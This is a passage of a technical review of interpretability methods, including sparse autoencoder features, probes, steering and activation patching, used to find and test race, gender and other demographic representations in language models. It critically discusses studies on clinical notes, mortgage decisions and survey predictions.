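None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. The feature clearly affects the answers, but it is harder to say that race caused the change. Since the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, amplifying it may add the idea of violence directly. The comparison with the white features isn't exact either, because those features came from later layers. The researchers also chose each strength $\alpha$ partly because it produced many "yes" answers on a separate set of 100 patients.

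Setting the race feature to zero worked well on a simple task. The researchers asked the model for 500 invented patients with each condition and measured the share who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
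| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting race-related features to zero hardly worked on more realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models pairs of case descriptions that differed in the patient's stated race, and in one dataset also in the name, and asked about the risk of one of the three conditions or about pain medication. Race significantly changed the balance between "yes" and "no" in all five tests. Setting all seven or nine race-related features to zero changed that balance by no more than 2.9%. It narrowed the gap between Black and white patients slightly in two tests and not at all in the other three. Setting features to zero in five layers at once was no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tests.

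Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and more entangled with medical concepts in realistic tasks. If so, a feature can help find a group without containing everything the model represents about that group.

Results for other attributes are also inconsistent. When Tumurchuluun and colleagues removed disability features one at a time, measured bias rose by an average of 0.280 with one collection of SAEs, fell by 0.090 with another, and barely changed with two others.

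### A search that found nothing

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran a similar search on mortgage applications and found no race features. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. Gemma-3-12B approved almost equal shares of the two groups, 27.13% and 27.27%.

The model's representations still differed depending on the name. At each layer, the researchers calculated $\mu$, the average difference between the representations of the two versions at the last token. They then added $\alpha\mu$ to the representations of 32 approved applications with white names. In layers 18 to 24, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials at $\alpha = 40$. Subtracting $\alpha\mu$ from the representations of approved applications with Black names had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, by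 contrast, decisions on applications with Black names were the easiest to change.

These pushes were far outside the normal range. The vector $\mu$ is about 1% as long as a representation, so $\alpha = 40$ adds a vector about 40% as long. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built difference vectors from pairs of names of the same race. These vectors were much less effective, but they were also much shorter, and the researchers multiplied them by the same values of $\alpha$. A fairer control would scale all the vectors to the same length. The steering results are therefore good evidence that the model's decisions are sensitive to this direction, but weaker evidence that they are sensitive to it because it represents race.

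The researchers regressed each SAE feature's activation on the race associated with the name, controlling for credit score, income, county and loan terms. None of the top features in the four layers they tested had anything to do with race.

| | Clinical notes | Mortgage applications |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Gemma-3, 12B |
| SAE features | About 16,000 | About 16,000 |
| Clues to race | Some explicit mentions, plus indirect clues | The applicant's name |
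| Tokens | All, using the maximum | Apparently only the last |
| Ranking | Sparse logistic regression | Regression with controls |
| Race feature found | Yes | No |

Tripathy and Buckmann offer two explanations. Information about race may be spread over many features, or an SAE with 16,000 features may be too small to capture it.

The second explanation is easy to test, because the collection these SAEs come from also has versions with about 64,000, 256,000 and a million features for the same four layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Google's guide to the SAEs for a smaller Gemma-3 model, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features. Still, size can't be the whole explanation, since SAEs with 16,000 features were enough to find a race feature in the clinical notes.

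The first explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to predict race from the best feature, then the best 16, then the best 128. If accuracy rose steadily, the information would be spread across many features. If accuracy stayed near chance while an ordinary probe on the same representations succeeded, the SAE would have lost the information.

An SAE could lose the signal because the signal is so weak. Reconstruction error depends on squared lengths, and a vector 1% as long as the representation accounts for only 0.01% of its squared length, so omitting it would barely increase the error.

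The search may also have missed a feature. If the researchers read only the last token, they would have missed any feature that activates on the name alone. Ranking by the size of $\beta_j$ also favours features with large activations over those that respond weakly but consistently to race. Searching the name tokens and ranking by statistical significance would take little extra work. Until someone does this, the failed search is poor evidence about how the model represents race.

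### Comparison with ordinary probes

If a researcher already has labelled texts, an ordinary probe usually detects the group at least as well as a probe trained on SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 tasks by adding SAE probes to a toolkit of five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

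The researchers had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, because a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers.

| Condition | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
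| Changed texts | Eight tasks, with changes such as translation | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

This is strong evidence against using SAEs to compensate for scarce labels. But it doesn't cover groups that make up less than 5% of a dataset, as many do, and the tasks include gender but not race or religion.

One feature shows why changed texts were difficult. Its AUROC for detecting the phrase "living room" was 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all. A feature for "Muslim" in English might likewise fail on French comments.

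Comparisons between SAE probes and ordinary probes also depend on how each pools tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a learned weighted average. Ahsan and Wallace used the maximum over tokens and report no ordinary probe on the same notes, so their AUROCs don't show that the SAE had an advantage.

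Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) combined the two approaches in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, a study of models that grade spoken English. They trained linear classifiers for gender, age and first language on SAE features, then used the decoder to turn each classifier's weights $d_z$ into a direction in the model's activation space, $W_{\text{dec}}\,d_z$. Some groups were small, such as the 97 Japanese speakers among 1,657 people.

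The SAE features made the groups easier to separate, but their directions were less closely aligned with changes in the grade than ordinary CAVs. The decoder can produce only directions that the SAE has learned to reconstruct, so these directions omit anything else that affects the grade. An auditor who used only the SAE directions could underestimate a group's influence on the grade.

### When the search is worth doing

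Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified, even if other methods are better for known ones. The evidence on race and gender mostly supports this. A researcher who has labels and wants to detect women or Muslims in new texts should start with an ordinary probe.

The search is more useful for finding concepts that a group's direction might be mixed with. In the clinical notes, it identified cocaine use and incarceration as candidates, which the researchers hadn't specified in advance. Someone with a race direction could then measure the edit shift to test whether that direction is mixed with cocaine use.

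An ordinary probe can provide some of the same clues. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which exposed a flaw in its training data. But a probe's single score may combine several concepts, some of which an SAE can list separately.

The search is also worth trying when there are no labelled texts, if someone has already published SAEs for the model. Looking through feature descriptions takes minutes, and rewriting the promising ones using the researcher's own texts takes little longer. If no relevant feature turns up, the next step is to label some texts and train a probe, because the group may be easy to read from the representations even if the SAE has no feature for it.

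## Testing whether the model uses the attribute

An attribute can be easy to read from a model's representations but have no effect on the output, because the output depends on what the later layers do with those representations. In the two-number example, "woman" adds (1, 0) to a representation and "nurse" adds (0.5, 1). Suppose the model's output is the second number. A probe still reads gender perfectly along (1, −0.5), but the output is the same for women and men in the same job.

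A language model may represent gender because it will later have to choose between "he" and "she", even if gender is irrelevant to the current question. An earlier layer may also have already used the information, which stays in the vector because each layer adds to what is already there.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that BERT's vectors can contain information that its word predictions barely depend on. A linear probe on the vectors that feed those predictions could tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing detailed parts of speech, which a probe could identify with 90% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy to 12%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced word-prediction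 accuracy, though six is too few to measure a correlation well.

### Removing the direction

To test whether a model depends on a direction, a researcher estimates it on one set of texts, then runs the model on others and deletes the direction at the chosen layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent which language they are using, writes the deletion as

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

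where $d$ is the direction scaled to length one and $\mu$ is the average representation. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the outputs. A new probe trained on $h'$ should fail to find the attribute, or the removal was incomplete.

The choice of vector matters. The table's example is a woman who isn't a nurse, with $\mu$ set to zero and the second number again used as the output.

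| Intervention | New representation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Remove the direction (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Remove the direction (1, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Add (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Add (1, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The output doesn't depend on gender, but intervening with the probe vector (1, −0.5) changes it. Intervening with the vector that the model adds for "woman", which the difference of means estimates on balanced data, correctly leaves the output unchanged.

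Any deletion can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the attribute, so the researcher should delete the same number of random directions for comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows how much this control matters. It repeats part of the BERT experiment with the original method, INLP, and with mean projection. INLP trains a classifier, removes its direction and starts again, while mean projection removes one difference of means for each class. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

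| Method | Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Grammatical relations | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| INLP | Detailed parts of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| INLP | Broad parts of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | Grammatical relations | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Mean projection | Detailed parts of speech | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
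| Mean projection | Broad parts of speech | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The fall to 8.7% does not show that BERT uses grammatical relations, because random removal did even more damage. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so 779 removals leave little of them. Mean projection and LEACE both pass the test for all three properties.

Removing a random direction may be too weak a control for removing a single gender direction. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/3,072 of the variance, so removing it changes almost nothing. A stronger control would remove a direction with as much variance as the gender direction, such as one for the topic of the text.

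Removing an attribute also deletes whatever is correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the attribute's true labels as extra inputs and retrained the layers after the removal. If the labels restore performance, losing the attribute is enough to explain the damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used this check with mean projection and recovered accuracy to about 97%, though the retraining may account for some of that recovery.

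### Steering along the direction

Steering adds to the direction instead of deleting it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two groups along $d$, so $\alpha = 1$ moves a typical text from one group's average to the other's. Larger values of $\alpha$ may produce representations that no real text would produce. *Steering the Language Axis* uses a random vector scaled to the same length as the push as a control, because a long enough push in any direction can change an output.

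Researchers who steer a model also need to check the quality of its text. In *It's How You Ask*, steering slightly towards wording associated with women made the model hedge more, but steering strongly made its text incoherent. If the output is a yes-or-no answer, this breakdown can look like a change of decision. To detect it, researchers can count how many answers remain valid and measure the text's perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability.

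A positive result shows that the model can respond to the direction, but the model may not rely on it when nobody intervenes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

The features that a probe relies on most can also differ from those that most affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true statements into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features from the probe's list alone and 1% for random features. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False".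 The gap was narrower, 12% compared with 9%, when they chose a smaller set of features using half of the statements and tested it on the other half.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

To swap activations, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the same application from a woman and from a man, and copies part of one run into the other. If $x$ is the original activation and $x_{\text{donor}}$ the one from the other input, the new activation is

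$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x_{\text{donor}} - x)$$

where $\alpha = 1$ is a full replacement. The method is called activation patching. Its advantage over steering is that the copied values come from a real text. Its weakness is that they include everything that differs between the two inputs. *It's How You Ask* used 1,034 pairs of prompts, one worded in a style associated with women and one in a style associated with men. Swapping had the strongest effects in the earliest layers, but those prompts differ in many words, so the effects can't be put down to gender alone.

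Useful controls are activations from a donor in the same group, a donor's activations with their values shuffled, and the text's own activations, which should change nothing.

### Searching many places

Researchers often try an intervention at every layer and report the best result. With 32 independent layers and a 5% threshold, this would produce at least one false alarm 81% of the time if no layer had a real effect. One remedy is a max-statistic permutation test. For matched pairs, the researcher flips the sign of each pair's effect at random, using the same flips at every layer, and records the largest result across all layers. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the best result tends to be when there is no effect. To pass at the 5% threshold, the actual best result must exceed 95% of these maxima.

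Researchers also should not choose where to intervene based only on how well the attribute can be read there. *COMPASS* (2026) points out that a difference of means can be computed for any attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step), including heads that have no effect on the output.

### When nothing happens

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an uninformative null result. Its experiment steered a model's internal states towards a different answer, with a push 40% as long as the state itself. As a check planned in advance, steering at the answer position should have changed the answer, but it did so in none of 400 cases. This showed that the tool didn't work, so the paper draws no conclusion from the steering, even though zero out of 400 would ordinarily suggest a true rate below 1%.

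A null result is informative only if the same intervention detects an effect in a case where one is known to exist. The researcher should also decide in advance how large an effect would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes effects of that size. Even then, the model may have used another copy of the attribute, elsewhere in the vector or in another layer, in place of the one removed.

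### Readable, faithful, used

Robbani tested all this on demographic groups in Mistral-7B, with real survey answers as an outside standard. The study covers 169 groups, each defined by two characteristics, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat. The comparison had four steps:

1. For every two groups of the same type, measure how far apart their answers were in 15 waves of a Pew survey panel, averaged over up to 300 questions.
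2. Describe each group to the model in four different wordings and record its activations at 1,089 places, including all 1,024 attention heads.
3. At each place, measure how far apart the groups' activations are.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

A high correlation means that groups with similar opinions have similar activations, a property that Robbani calls fidelity. With 1,024 heads to choose from, the best one will have a high correlation just by chance. When Robbani shuffled the groups, the best head still reached 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5% of runs. With the unshuffled groups, the best head scored higher than this for all six types. The table gives the best head's fidelity after two corrections for selection, but the figures for the layer vectors are uncorrected.

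| Type of group | Fidelity, best layer vector | Fidelity, best head | Effect of swapping the identity in the prompt | Swapping layer 11's heads (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
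| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

One head in layer 11 had correlations of 0.33 to 0.67 across all the types, with the lowest for race combined with religion. Part of any match could come from the wording of the group names, since groups with similar names may hold similar opinions. After Robbani controlled for this, the correlation for race and religion fell to 0.23 and was no longer significant (p = 0.056), while the other five types stayed between 0.35 and 0.59. Race and religion was also the only type to fail in a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Survey noise can't explain the weakness, because simulated repeat surveys agreed almost perfectly.

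Robbani then replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's prediction came to the new group's real answers. The average gain was about 0.004, well under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. Shifts in the wrong direction lower this average, so the answers may have moved by more than that. The fourth column of the table comes from a different set of questions, on which the average was 3.2%, or 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral.

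These small effects leave little for an internal swap to reproduce. Robbani swapped all 32 heads of a layer at the tokens that state the identity, using 12 pairs of groups for each type and 20 questions per pair. Answers about the same pair aren't independent, so the p-values treat each pair as one observation. At layer 11, chosen beforehand, the swap had a clear effect only for the race and ideology type, which has one of the lower fidelities. There it produced 42% of the effect of changing the prompt. Education and income, which has one of the higher fidelities, showed no detectable effect at any layer. In a search of all 32 layers, no type had a significant effect after correction.

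For race and religion, swapping only the best all-round head moved the predictions, on average, away from the donor group's real answers. In all 12 pairs, it did worse than swapping a random head. A scrambled donor changed the output about twice as much but in no consistent direction, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

This is good evidence that fidelity is a poor guide to whether the model uses an attribute, at least in Mistral-7B, but weaker evidence that the model ignores any particular identity. A test on twelve pairs can detect only fairly consistent effects, and Robbani read the answers from the probabilities of option letters, which may differ from what the model would write. The fidelities also come from prompts without a survey question. When the prompts included one, the correlation for education and income at the layer 11 head fell from 0.67 to 0.10, which makes the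 missing effect less surprising.

### Recognising groups and stereotyping them

If a model needs the same features to recognise a group and to stereotype it, removing the stereotype also removes the recognition. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether this is true of Gemma-2-9B. They had the model assign a race or gender to 400 first names, to test recognition, and to 41 professions, to test stereotyping. They then set the top 100 sparse autoencoder features in each layer to zero.

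They chose the features either by attribution (how much a feature affects the probability of the answer) or by correlation (how closely its activation follows the group). Bias is how far the answers are from an equal split between groups, with a maximum of 2 for the four races and 1 for the two genders.

| Features set to zero | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions |
|---|---|---|
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
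| Race: attribution, from names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: correlation, from names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race: correlation, from professions | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender: attribution, from names | 88.0% | 0.644 |

For race, removing the attribution features reduced bias by 34% while accuracy on names fell by only two points, so bias and accuracy on names seem at least partly separate. Removing the features that tracked race most closely increased bias. The attribution features responded to things like dates, code and technical language, so someone looking for a "race feature" would have passed over them.

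The gender result is much weaker than the 6% reduction makes it seem. Three professions (cook, CEO and supervisor) account for nearly all of the reduction. Each profession appeared eight times, and changing one of eight identical answers would produce a drop of the size reported for CEO and supervisor. The whole reduction could come from three changed answers.

The race result also needs a control. Random answers would be close to equal shares, so a slightly damaged model could look less biased, and Shan and Mueller don't report removing random features for comparison. Their quality checks partly address this concern. For the best race result, perplexity rose by only 3.4% and 93.4% of labels were valid. But on a separate test of 240 sentences that defy gender stereotypes, removing any of four different sets of features raised accuracy from 70% to between 78% and 80%. Since removing such different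 sets helped about equally, removing random features might help too. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, the race result did not hold, and every removal increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names.

### Neurons that respond to race and ethnicity

*Tracing the Latent Threads* looks for individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a probe for race, picked neurons in the last four layers whose output pointed along the probe's direction, and kept those that promoted related words. They found one set of neurons using clinical notes that state the patient's race, and another using notes with indirect clues, such as "Pt required a Spanish interpreter". The first set promoted words like "Asian" and "African", and the second promoted names of places like Russia and Haiti.

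The models then had to infer race from the indirect clues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. To correct such errors, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by 5 and made them all negative. Doing this to the direct neurons corrected all of the misclassified notes they tested in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. Changing the indirect neurons had less effect. When the researchers used a factor of 20, 63% of Qwen's answers were no longer valid labels.

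These results show that the neurons can suppress a label, but they are poor evidence that the neurons caused the errors. When Llama mislabelled white patients, its direct neurons for "Asian" already had negative activations on average, so they were making that label less likely even before the intervention. Setting them to zero would have tested whether they contributed to the errors. The indirect neurons were more active, but changing them had less effect. Qwen made only 36 errors in total and Mistral only 21, and the study reports no control with random neurons.

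### What an auditor can infer

Suppose an auditor finds a gender direction in a model that screens job applications. The direction alone doesn't show that the model treats women and men differently. A simpler test is to change the gender in the applications and see whether the decisions change. If they do, removing the direction can show how much of the effect passes through it:

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap after removal}}{\text{gap before removal}}$$

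If removing the gender direction cuts the gap in invitations from 10 percentage points to 4, while removing a comparable control direction leaves it at 10, then 60% of the gap depends on the gender direction. The rest may come from a second representation of gender, or from an earlier layer that had already turned gender into a lower estimate of competence. The auditor should also check that the model still prefers qualified applicants, because a model that decides at random would have no gap either.

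A finding that decisions don't change applies only to the task and prompts tested. Mistral's survey predictions barely responded to identity, but *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones when profiles stated these attributes. In the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, approval rates were almost equal, yet strong steering along the difference between Black and white names reversed decisions. A model with equal outcomes may therefore still represent the attribute, and changing that representation may change its decisions, but the reversals don't show that the attribute affects decisions in normal use.
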